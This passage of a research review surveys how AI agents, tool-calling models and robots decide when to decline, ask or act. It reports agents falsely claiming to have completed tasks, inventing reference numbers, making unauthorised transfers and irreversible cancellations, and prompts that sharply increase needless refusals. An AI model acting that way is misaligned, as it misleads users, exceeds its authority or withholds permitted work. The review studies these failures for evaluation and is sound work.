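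Porcedda presented each item as a Noul, as a Choice between "False" and "True", and as a Score with ten levels of truth, then averaged ten answers of each type. The average error was 0.08 for Nouls, 0.11 for Scores and 0.24 for Choices. In the Choices, "True" usually got too much probability.

In Porcedda's explanation, Jev divides its belief among true (*T*), uncertain (*U*) and false (*F*), and a Choice drops the uncertain part and rescales the rest:

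$$P_{\text{Choice}}(\text{True}) = \frac{T}{T+F} = \frac{T}{1-U}$$

For example, beliefs of 0.400, 0.367 and 0.233 would produce a Choice probability of 0.632 for "True". Removing an unknown class from a softmax would have the same effect. Porcedda takes *T* from the Score answers and estimates *U* with a fitted curve, approximately

$$U = T^{0.53}(1-T)^{1.01}$$

Using the curve in reverse to correct the Choice probabilities halves their average error, from 0.24 to 0.12. (Porcedda also reports a median score of 0.978 out of 1, but for a range of probabilities averaging 0.29 in width, which is an easier target than a single number.)

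The correction works, but a preference for "True" could also explain why. If a statement has a 0.5 chance of being true, the curve gives 0.50 for true, 0.34 for uncertain and 0.16 for false, so the Choice probability of "True" is 0.76. A neutral "I don't know" would take equally from true and false, leaving the probability of "True" at 0.5. Jev is sensitive to option names. Tang and Zheng describe a study in which swapping the names "yes" and "no" between two descriptions lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581.

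Porcedda acknowledges that the results don't prove that Jev represents a third truth value. Jev also rarely gave such an answer in the medical test, choosing "I don't know" on 18 of 1,373 questions. Even if the explanation is right, being unsure between true and false differs from having no option that fits, because one of the two is always correct.

### One joint choice or separate yes/no questions

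Asking a yes/no question about each option removes the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, but the answers aren't consistently better. Porcedda's results favour yes/no questions. Tang and Zheng also mention a study of simulated populations in which asking one Noul per option and rescaling the answers to sum to 1 gave much better calibration than a Choice. However, rescaling discards the information needed to tell that no option fits. For a teapot, probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 for cat, dog and horse would become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which would make cat look like a plausible answer.

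Munot found the opposite on lists with at least two correct options. For each model and collection, Munot chose the threshold that most often selected all the correct options and nothing else. Choice probabilities did so on 34% to 64% of lists, compared with 24% to 54% for yes/no questions, and were better in eight of nine comparisons, all except d1 on the legal cases. Seeing the alternatives together seems to help the models rank them. This test doesn't show which format is better for identifying lists with no correct option, because every list had some.

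The wording of a yes/no question also affects the scores. One HotpotQA question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and two passages give their dates of birth. In a Choice, Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07. When asked separately whether each passage "supports the answer", it gave 0.31 and 0.14, so it would have rejected both at a threshold of 0.5. When asked whether each contained information that answers part of the question, it gave 0.63 and 0.52.

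No single threshold suits all yes/no questions. In Munot's tests, the best thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.63. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev slightly underestimated "yes" on single questions, giving it an average probability of 0.47 when 52% of the answers were "yes". When they asked about many rare labels at once, the average probability was 0.21, but only 4% of the labels applied. They then used 1,000 labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each label. On a collection of unfair contract terms, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.75.

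Asking about each option separately becomes riskier as the list grows. Suppose a system rejects a list only when every option falls below the threshold, and each wrong option has an independent 5% chance of passing. When no option is correct, at least one will still pass on 40% of ten-option lists and 98% of 77-option lists. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but reject more correct options.

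The two formats can also be combined. For long lists, TypeSafe describes scoring the options independently and then making a joint choice, but none of the 28 papers Tang and Zheng reviewed had tested this procedure. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho suggest adding a separate question about whether the input contains enough information to answer, but they haven't tested this either.

Access to a model's internal features provides another way to reject a list when none of the options fits. *RSAJEV* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a small open model that classifies aerial photographs by choosing a letter in a single step. In one test with 14 known and 7 unknown types of scene, the model was more confident on the unknown types, with an AUROC of 0.38. The AUROC was 0.76 with weights trained without the unknown types. Comparing the model's internal features with stored examples of each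 known class gave AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 across four tests. Users of Jev, d1 and Luna can't make this comparison because the hosted services return probabilities but not internal features.

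## Trials of software agents when no available tool or action fits

Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, tested the decision model Jev on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of how well models use software tools. Jev was 98.4% accurate at choosing which tool an agent should call, but only 52.0% accurate at deciding whether the agent should call one.

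### How an agent decides to call a tool

An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop to carry out a task in several steps. At each step, the program sends the model the user's request, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and some parameters, which are blanks the model fills in. A weather tool, for example, might have parameters for the city and the date. A language model replies either with ordinary text or with a call that names a tool and gives a value for each parameter. The program runs the call, adds the result to the record and starts the next step.

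Many language models begin a tool call with a special marker, which is an entry in the vocabulary like any word. The first entry the model generates therefore largely determines whether it calls a tool. It makes a call if the marker is the most probable entry, but usually explains that it can't help if a word such as "I" or "The" is more probable. The model often names the tool only after the marker, when it is already committed to a call.

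The two decisions also require different information. A model can choose between a weather tool and a calendar tool just by comparing them. But deciding whether to call either one requires judging whether the better one would do what the user wants. If somebody asks for train times and the only tool is a calendar, comparison alone would select the calendar, even though it can't provide them.

Wu and Lim's figure for choosing a tool comes from 1,800 decisions, in which they gave Jev 300 requests with lists of 2 to 64 tools. Its accuracy was 99.0% with 2 tools and 98.7% with 64. The extra tools were all for unrelated topics, and Jev never picked one. The test therefore shows that Jev can ignore irrelevant tools when the right one is available, but it is weaker evidence of how well Jev separates similar tools.

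The 52.0% figure comes from only 100 cases, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 62%, which is still far below 98.4%. Jev wrongly declined only 1% of the time, so nearly all its errors were calls it should not have made. Its average confidence in these wrong calls was 0.778, so at least a quarter of them must have been above 0.7. A system that acted above that threshold would have made those calls.

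Wu and Lim found a similar contrast in 1,440 simulated decisions. Jev made no errors in the 720 decisions about choosing tools, retrieving information and following a workflow. It was right in 68.8% of the decisions about clarification and 51.2% of those about risk. In these harder decisions, it often had to judge whether it had enough information or authority to act. Increasing the list from 10 to 50 actions lowered overall accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, mainly because of the harder decisions.

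The other actions on the list also affected how harmful the mistakes were. In another 240 decisions, Wu and Lim included a wrong action that would have been right if one fact had been different. Jev's accuracy was almost the same whether this action only looked something up (84.2%) or made a permanent change (83.3%), but it made irreversible mistakes in 1.7% of decisions in the first case and 10.0% in the second.

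### When the wrong tool fits the request

To test whether models reject irrelevant tools, researchers often pair each request with a randomly chosen tool. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* that this makes the test too easy, because the details of the request rarely fit the tool's parameters.

In their example, a user asks whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool checks whether Nintendo Switch games are on sale, and its parameters are the game's title and the region. The model can fill in both from the user's request, but the tool would check the wrong console's games.

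Liu, Lin and colleagues built a test called SABEval from 5,050 such mismatches. They turned each of 101 tool templates into a family of tools with the same parameters but different subjects, such as PlayStation games and Nintendo games. They then paired each request with the wrong tool from its family, so every call was an error. The table shows how often five small open models made a call. For the last column, the researchers added four more parameters to each tool and matching details to each request.

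| Model | Random tool | Tool with matching parameters | Four more matching parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

A test with randomly chosen tools would suggest that these models almost never call an irrelevant tool. The Nintendo tool resembles the right one in most respects, like the near unknowns in the image tests.

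To check that the matching parameters caused the errors, Liu, Lin and colleagues changed one parameter at a time. For example, they replaced the Nintendo tool's region parameter with one for whether to include add-on content. The tool was as irrelevant as before, but "Canadian" no longer matched any of its parameters, and there was no value to fill the new one. Such changes lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls from 53% to 23%.

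Similar wording can't fully explain the errors. In another experiment, the researchers moved details from the request into the tool's description and removed the matching parameters. For instance, a tool that recommended sandals became one that recommended sandals for men. This brought the tool's text closer to the request, but Qwen3-8B made fewer wrong calls (57% instead of 83% after four such changes).

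Qwen3-32B made wrong calls on 62% of the requests with one added parameter, slightly more than the three smaller Qwen models did. On a smaller sample, written reasoning reduced wrong calls from 47% to 31% for Qwen3-8B and from 51% to 29% for Qwen3-14B.

### Two competing pathways inside the model

Liu, Lin and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce these errors. They studied its attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An attention weight sets how much information a head carries between two positions. To measure the model's leaning towards a call, they used the gap between two log-probabilities:

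$$\text{gap} = \log P(\text{call marker}) - \log P(\text{likeliest refusal word})$$

If the marker has a probability of 0.6 and the most likely refusal word has 0.3, the gap is log 2, or 0.69, and the model makes a call. The influence of an attention weight is how much the gap would change if the weight were zero. For a weight α, this is approximately α multiplied by the derivative of the gap with respect to α. The approximation lets researchers estimate the influence of every weight without rerunning the model for each one.

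Many weights influence the gap for reasons unrelated to relevance, such as the format of the reply, so the researchers compared each example with an altered version. Replacing the Nintendo tool with the correct PlayStation tool showed which weights responded to the tool's purpose. Replacing a parameter showed which weights responded to the match between details and blanks.

These comparisons revealed two pathways. One checks the tool's purpose and makes the model more likely to refuse an irrelevant tool, while the other matches details to parameters and makes a call more likely. When the models wrongly made a call, the purpose pathway was weaker and the matching pathway stronger than when they refused. A model may therefore detect some evidence that the tool is for the wrong console and still call it because the matching details have more influence.

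The repair rebalances the pathways while the model is running by multiplying the attention weights in the purpose pathway by 1.1 to 1.5 and those in the matching pathway by 0.5 to 0.9. The table compares it with other remedies for Qwen3-8B on tool families that the researchers had not used to find the pathways.

| Remedy | Wrong calls, matching parameters | Wrong calls, four more matching parameters |
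|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 82.4% |
| Instruction to point out when no tool can be used | 19.9% | 66.2% |
| One full example of a correct refusal | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Rebalanced pathways | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of refusals | 1.4% | 4.4% |

Showing the model a full example of a refusal made its performance much worse. Liu, Lin and colleagues suggest that seeing another complete tool definition strengthened the model's tendency to match details to parameters. When they described the example in a sentence instead, the results were close to those with no remedy.

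Rebalancing had little effect on ordinary tool use. On ACEBench, a test in which suitable tools are available, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 67% on tasks that needed one call and rose from 62% to 66% on tasks that needed several at once. The changes for the other four models were no larger. Fine-tuning prevented more wrong calls than rebalancing did, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also prevented calls to suitable tools.

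### Pairs of possible and impossible tasks

A model that never called a tool would get a perfect score on SABEval. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other is the same except for one change that means the agent should refuse or ask a question. The change might remove a tool, leave out an essential detail or make two instructions contradict each other. The tasks take place in 42 simulated environments with working tools for files, flights, shopping and so on.

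The main measure, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts gets the second task in every pair wrong, and one that always refuses gets the first wrong, so both score zero. An agent that ignored the content and acted at random with probability *a* would have an expected score of *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%.

For tasks that change something, such as deleting a file, an agent must pass two tests. A program checks whether the agent carried out the critical action, and a language model judges whether its final message was a refusal or a question. An agent that deletes the file and then says it refused therefore fails. For tasks that only ask for information, the score depends only on the final message.

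Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest paired accuracy of the 17 models, at 59.5% and 59.4%, and GPT-4o had the lowest, at 33.0%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined.

Newer models that were better at completing tasks were not always better at recognising when to decline. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the pass rate rose from 74% to 87% on tasks the models should carry out, but fell from 70% to 61% on tasks they should decline. DeepSeek's pass rates moved in the same directions between V3.2 and V4 Pro. In the Claude and Gemini families, the more capable models were better at declining.

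The software around the model can also affect the results. When the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 in a different agent program, its pass rate rose from 79% to 92% on tasks it should decline and fell from 76% to 70% on tasks it should carry out. The model also ran on a different company's servers in that test, so the program may not explain the whole change.

### When a necessary tool is missing

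In 34 of the pairs, the change removed a tool that the task needed and left no substitute. This was the easiest of the eight categories, with an average paired accuracy of 67%, compared with 28% for tasks with conflicting evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 86.1% and GPT-4o 38.0%. Whenever Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two larger Claude models passed the possible version of a task, they also declined the version with the missing tool.

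These results look much better than those on SABEval, perhaps partly because most of the models are more capable. The tests also differ in how easy the problem is to notice. In one AgentAbstain task, the agent was instructed to check the availability of disaster relief supplies with a particular tool before requesting them, but that tool was missing. An agent can notice this by looking for the tool on the list, whereas the Nintendo tool seems to provide everything the PlayStation request needs. High scores on tasks with missing tools may therefore not carry over to cases where a similar tool is available.

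Claude Opus 4.7 told the user that the checking tool was missing and offered three ways to proceed. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools but reported that it had submitted the request. It made up a reference number for the submission and quantities such as 1,200 bottles of water and 450 medical kits.

Some agents used another tool when the one they needed was missing. In a task about student financial aid, the missing tool was the one for reading a student's application. Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that checked something else, then wrote that it had reviewed the application and found no payment schedule. In another task, an agent told the user that it had no tool for counting words, but still carried out the later steps that depended on the count.

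### Agents that act before they decline

Across all eight categories, the agents correctly declined in 59.9% of the runs where they should have. In 19.7% they went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8% they took no critical action but didn't tell the user anything was wrong, so the user might have assumed the job was done. Counting these silent stops as correct would raise the best paired accuracy to 74.7%.

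In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the judge classified the final message as declining although the agent had already acted. Some of these actions were irreversible. In one task, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the user without a flight. Even with clear instructions, an agent could make the same mistake if it had a tool for cancelling flights but none for booking them.

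GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that they lacked a tool to verify them. In about one in ten runs on tasks that would change something and that it should have declined, GPT-5.1 acted but claimed to have declined. An agent could avoid some of these errors by checking that it has a suitable tool for every step before it takes the first irreversible one.

The agents did not seem to take more care when a mistake would have lasting effects. The judge classified 63% of their replies to tasks that would change something as refusals, compared with 62% for tasks that only asked for information. In categories where the problem appeared partway through a task, 74% of failures came from agents that carried on after seeing the evidence in a tool's output.

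### Impossible tasks on a screen

Some agents use a phone or computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking, typing or scrolling. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) changed ordinary instructions for such agents so that nobody could sensibly follow them. Some contradicted themselves, such as one to save a file by clicking a delete button. Others didn't match the screen, such as one to click a red button when every button was blue.

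The agents could end the task by choosing an action called "terminate", which was the only correct response to an impossible instruction. The ten models succeeded on more than 70% of ordinary instructions on average, but on fewer than 10% of impossible ones. Instead of terminating, some clicked without considering whether the instruction made sense, while others mentioned the conflict in their written reasoning and then clicked anyway.

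Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a prompt telling the agent to check the instruction for conflicts within itself or with the screen, and to terminate if it found one. The second, ConflictGuard, combined this prompt with steering, which changes the model's internal features. The table shows success rates for three of the models. The researchers did not apply steering to GPT-5.

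| Model | Remedy | Ordinary instructions | Self-contradictory instructions | Instructions that don't match the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | None | 74.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | Prompt | 73.8% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | Prompt and steering | 71.4% | 44.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
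| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompt and steering | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

With the prompt, GPT-5 terminated about half of the impossible tasks without doing worse on ordinary ones. The prompt barely affected UI-Venus, which its developers had trained specifically to operate screens. Such training may teach a model to respond to every instruction with a click or some other action.

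ConflictGuard's steering works in two stages. Using 300 pairs of possible and impossible instructions for each type of conflict, Huang and colleagues found a direction *d* in the model's features that separates the two. They also found a direction *v* that separates terminating from clicking. When the agent is running, the system measures the cosine similarity between its current features *h* and *d*. If the similarity is above a threshold, the system changes the features to

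$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength of the push towards terminating. If the similarity is below the threshold for both types of conflict, the features stay as they were. This gives the agent a separate feasibility check and connects the result directly to the stop action.

The benchmark scores agents strictly. One instruction asks the agent to reply to an email by clicking the back arrow, and the benchmark counts any response except terminating as a failure, though many people would assume a slip and click "reply". Stopping is easier to justify when the instruction would delete a file. ConflictGuard was set up with instructions from the same benchmark it was tested on, so it may do worse on other kinds of impossible task.

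*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) gives another reason for caution about steering. The benchmark requires an agent to choose between calling a tool, asking for missing information and abstaining because no tool is suitable, then tests whether it handles the next part of the conversation correctly. With Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored slightly higher than prompting on the first decision (42.00% against 40.50%) but much lower on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.50%). On the other two models, prompting also did better on the follow-up than every steering method in the comparison.

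ConflictGuard might avoid some of this damage because it intervenes only when it detects a conflict. But Huang and colleagues scored single actions, so their results can't show how well a steered agent would complete a whole task.

### The cost in needless refusals

A prompt that helps one model can make another refuse far too often. Liu, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to three models' prompts, telling them to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable with the available tools, and to refuse or ask a question if it wasn't. The table shows the pass rates before and after this change, and how often the models declined tasks they should have carried out.

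| Model | Tasks to carry out | Tasks to decline | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% → 84.7% | 44.0% → 75.1% | 5.4% → 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% → 87.6% | 43.0% → 67.0% | 7.6% → 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% → 56.4% | 79.0% → 92.9% | 18.8% → 40.7% |

Paired accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but fell from 59.1% to 51.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious. A milder sentence that only gave Opus permission to ask or decline still raised its needless refusals to 29.1%.

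Half of the tasks in this benchmark are ones the agent should decline, which is probably far more than most agents meet in practice. If a remedy lowers accuracy on possible tasks by *L* and raises it on impossible ones by *G*, overall accuracy improves only when the share of impossible tasks is greater than

$$\frac{L}{L+G}$$

For Gemini 3 Flash, *L* is 7.0 points and *G* is 31.1, so the prompt helps if the model should decline more than 18% of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the threshold is 59%. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on both kinds of task, so the prompt would help it whatever the proportion of each.

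The same calculation supports using ConflictGuard on the larger models. If the two types of impossible instruction are equally common, ConflictGuard improves Qwen3-VL-32B's overall accuracy when more than about 1.4% of instructions are impossible. For the 4B version, which lost 4.6 points on ordinary instructions, the threshold is about 11%.

These figures weight all errors equally. If failing an impossible task is ten times as bad as failing a possible one, *G* counts ten times as much, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 falls from 59% to 12%. A cautious prompt could therefore suit an agent that transfers money but be a nuisance in one that looks up opening hours.

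Training on impossible tasks can have a similar drawback. Fine-tuning gave the lowest rate of wrong calls on SABEval, but Tam and colleagues found that training a model to choose "none of the above" also made it reject more lists that contained the right answer. A designer would need to test a fine-tuned agent on both possible and impossible tasks, as AgentAbstain does.

### Handing the decision over

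An agent with low confidence that a tool fits can pass the decision to a stronger model or a person. REFLEX, a system built by Wu and Lim, lets Jev act when Jev's confidence is at least 0.5. If confidence is lower or the task requires writing, REFLEX calls a large language model. On 100 simulated tasks, REFLEX succeeded on 95%, compared with 88% for the large model alone, and reduced calls to the large model from 4.10 to 1.12 per task. Of the 251 decisions Jev made by itself, 250 were valid.

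Those tasks rarely exposed the weakness Jev showed on BFCL. There, it gave many of its wrong calls confidence scores high enough to pass the 0.5 threshold, so they would never have reached the large model. Raising the threshold would send more of these calls to the large model, but at 0.95, REFLEX called the large model about twice as often on the simulated tasks, and its success rate fell to 88%.

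A separate decision model isn't always the best way to decide when to ask for help. Wu and Lim used 60 customer-service tasks to compare REFLEX with a cheap language model that could itself pass a task to the large one.

| System | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 90.0% | $0.211 |
| REFLEX | 85.0% | $0.057 |
| Cheap model that can ask for help | 91.7% | $0.041 |

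With so few tasks, the differences in success could be due to chance. REFLEX was clearly cheaper than the large model alone, but the simpler system cost even less.

Handing over a decision also doesn't add a tool. If the only tool is for Nintendo games, a stronger model can help by recognising the problem and declining, but it can't check the PlayStation Store either. A person might be able to supply another tool or look up the answer. A clear message from the agent is therefore important, because if the agent stops silently, the person doesn't know what is missing.

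The fallback model can also fail. Wu and Lim repeated the simulated tasks with three different large models as the fallback. REFLEX failed 21 times, always in tasks where Jev had handed over at least one decision. The researchers traced every failure to what happened after the handover and found no wrong decision by Jev in any of them.

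## Trials of robots that can ask for help or refuse

If somebody tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the robot can ask which one to use. A wrong guess could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask.

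### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo has four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene, the request and some worked examples, then writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probabilities of the five letters become the options' scores.
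3. The program keeps every option that reaches a threshold set by conformal prediction.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from those that remain. If E is the right choice, the person supplies the missing action. If the right option has been dropped, the person stops the robot.

Scoring letters instead of whole plans avoids a bias against long sentences, which tend to have lower probabilities because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

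### Conformal prediction

To set the threshold, the designers collect *N* example situations and label the right option in each. The score for an example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. For a tolerated failure rate ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

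where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is *q*, the threshold is 1 − *q*.

Suppose there are nine examples, and the model gave the right option in each a probability of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each example's score is one minus that probability. With ε = 0.2, the threshold depends on the eighth-lowest score, since 10 × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so an option passes if its probability is at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else less than 0.1 for a new request, both bowls pass and the robot asks. If one plan has 0.75, only that plan passes and the robot acts.

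If the new request comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right option passes the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gets a lower threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks for help more often.

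The 80% is an average over possible sets of examples, and an unlucky set can produce too strict a threshold. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and added a margin so that the target would hold for 99% of such sets. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by the step where the right option had its lowest probability, so that the guarantee would cover the whole task.

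The guarantee covers the robot and the person together. Suppose the robot asks for help with 60 of 100 requests, and all 60 succeed. It could get 15 of the other 40 wrong and still meet an 85% target, even though more than a third of its unaided actions were mistakes.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the robot notices when the right plan is missing. Without option E, no threshold could help, because the right action would not be on the list. With E, the model still has to give it enough probability to pass the threshold, and E competes with the wrong plans just as "none of the above" does in exam questions. Suppose that 10% of the calibration requests need an unlisted plan and E never passes the threshold. The robot fails all of those requests but still reaches 85% overall if it succeeds on 94.4% of the rest. In a home where 40% of requests need an unlisted plan, its success rate drops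 to 57%. The guarantee doesn't apply there, because the requests don't come from the same source as the calibration examples.

Some of these failures are harmless. If two wrong plans pass the threshold, the robot asks for help and the person can stop it, but if only one passes, the robot carries it out.

### KnowNo's trials and successors

In simulation, Ren and colleagues had a robot arm move blocks and bowls in response to requests that were vague about the object, the number or the position. They ran 200 trials per method in each setting, with a target success rate of 85%, and KnowNo came closest to the target overall. At some success rates, it needed as much as 24% less help than a simpler method that adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a chosen level.

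The table shows results for two physical robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Trial | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, target 75% | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, target 75% | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
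| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help roughly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot needed it at least once in 92% of the trials. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan often enough to meet the target but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, that the text describes the scene correctly and that the person gives good answers.

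Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 on the kitchen requests, without a physical robot. It favoured the options labelled D and E, but KnowNo compensated by asking for help 86% of the time, which kept the share of right plans at 87%.

The difficulty in these trials came mostly from not knowing what the person wanted, and most later work has the same focus. *AmbiK* (2025) is a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks for comparing methods of this kind. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold, which reduces requests for help. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) applies conformal prediction to surgical instructions, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses it when translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and when. These methods still depend on calibration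 examples that resemble the robot's later work, and reducing requests for help is no improvement when the only remaining plan is wrong.

### Planners asked to do the impossible

Without a procedure like KnowNo's, language models that plan for robots usually fail to decline requests they should not carry out as stated. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six models 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets and 6,069 such requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined the most, at 39.0% of requests. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot actions, declined 16.5%.

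Across the six models, the rate was 41.3% when the requested object, such as a rubber duck, was absent, but only 2.6% when several objects matched the description. In those cases, the models usually picked one of the matching objects without asking. GPT-5.4 sometimes invented a target that wasn't in the picture, or proposed squeezing an object to learn something the robot had no sensor to detect. More reasoning made models in the GPT-5.4 family decline less often, and Yeke and colleagues suggest that it helps the models construct workarounds. On exam questions with no correct option, by contrast, written reasoning usually helped.

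Adding an instruction to decline when appropriate, along with some examples, raised the refusal rate on a sample of 1,000 requests from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But the benchmark contained only requests that should be declined, so it can't measure needless refusals. A similar prompt more than doubled needless refusals in the software agent Claude Opus 4.7.

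A mobile robot has a further problem, since it can't tell from one view that an object is missing from a room. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested navigation in scanned buildings with pairs of instructions, one naming an object in the room and the other naming an object that wasn't there. When they added a "not found" action to a standard navigation model, the model tended to give up before it had searched properly.

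The researchers' own system, ROAM, uses a trained model to reach the room, then language and vision models to search it. The benchmark's score combines reaching the room, deciding correctly, seeing enough of the room's objects and taking an efficient route. ROAM scored 6.1 out of 100, compared with 4.2 for the standard model and 1.0 and 1.5 for two systems based on language models. By this strict measure, all four were poor at establishing that something was absent.

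### Models that turn instructions into movement

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and an instruction and output movements, usually a short sequence at a time, without first writing a plan. They have no list of plans to which a designer could add option E, and many cannot reply in words.

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model called IVA to answer before it moves. They started from LLARVA, an existing model, and used 800 simulated episodes for each of nine tasks. In about 65% of the episodes, a tenth of the steps contained requests involving plausible but absent objects. For example, when told to close a safe in a scene that contained only a jar, the model learned to ask whether the person meant the jar. About another 20% of the episodes contained absurd requests, such as opening an elephant, which the model learned to refuse.

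IVA detected all of the plausible false requests. It also detected 97.78% of the absurd ones according to the paper's text, although the figures for the nine tasks average 95.6%. LLARVA, trained only on valid requests, detected none. On valid requests, IVA succeeded 42.67% of the time and LLARVA 38.67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results show that a VLA model can learn to refuse without an obvious loss of skill, but the test requests closely resembled those in training. The paper's overall score can also be misleading because it averages refusals and completed tasks. For example, IVA scored 50% on the jar-closing task even though it never closed a jar.

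Models without such training move almost regardless of the request. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six models in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible. With an empty instruction, every model moved in all 200 trials, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T also received impossible instructions, such as "paint the cabinet red". Both moved in every trial, and one completed some other task in 61% of trials and the other in 73%.

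One likely cause is the training data, which pair every instruction with a demonstration and contain no examples of staying still. Another is that a robot can infer the task from a familiar scene without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with them. In an example from *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot told to pick up salad dressing reached for the bottle's usual place even though the researchers had removed it.

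The models do sometimes follow instructions, however. When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T models the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the models completed that task in 92% and 96% of trials. The instruction determined which task the robot attempted but not whether it moved.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **An added sentence** telling the robot not to move if it had no task. It stopped none of the six models, and one model's success on ordinary instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
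- **A gate** that compares the first movements planned for the instruction with those planned for an empty one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. For five models, it worked in at least 96% of trials with empty or meaningless instructions. For the sixth, it wrongly blocked 22% of ordinary ones.
- **Fine-tuning** on empty and meaningless instructions paired with staying still. The model stopped completing tasks on such inputs, although in two of three training runs the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more.

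Fine-tuning didn't help when the requested object was absent. The robot always moved, and it completed some task in 66% to 70% of trials, compared with 63.5% without fine-tuning. It had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like an instruction, whereas IVA was trained on well-formed requests that were impossible in the scene. The gate has a related limitation, because it checks whether the words change the movement, not whether the robot can do what they describe.

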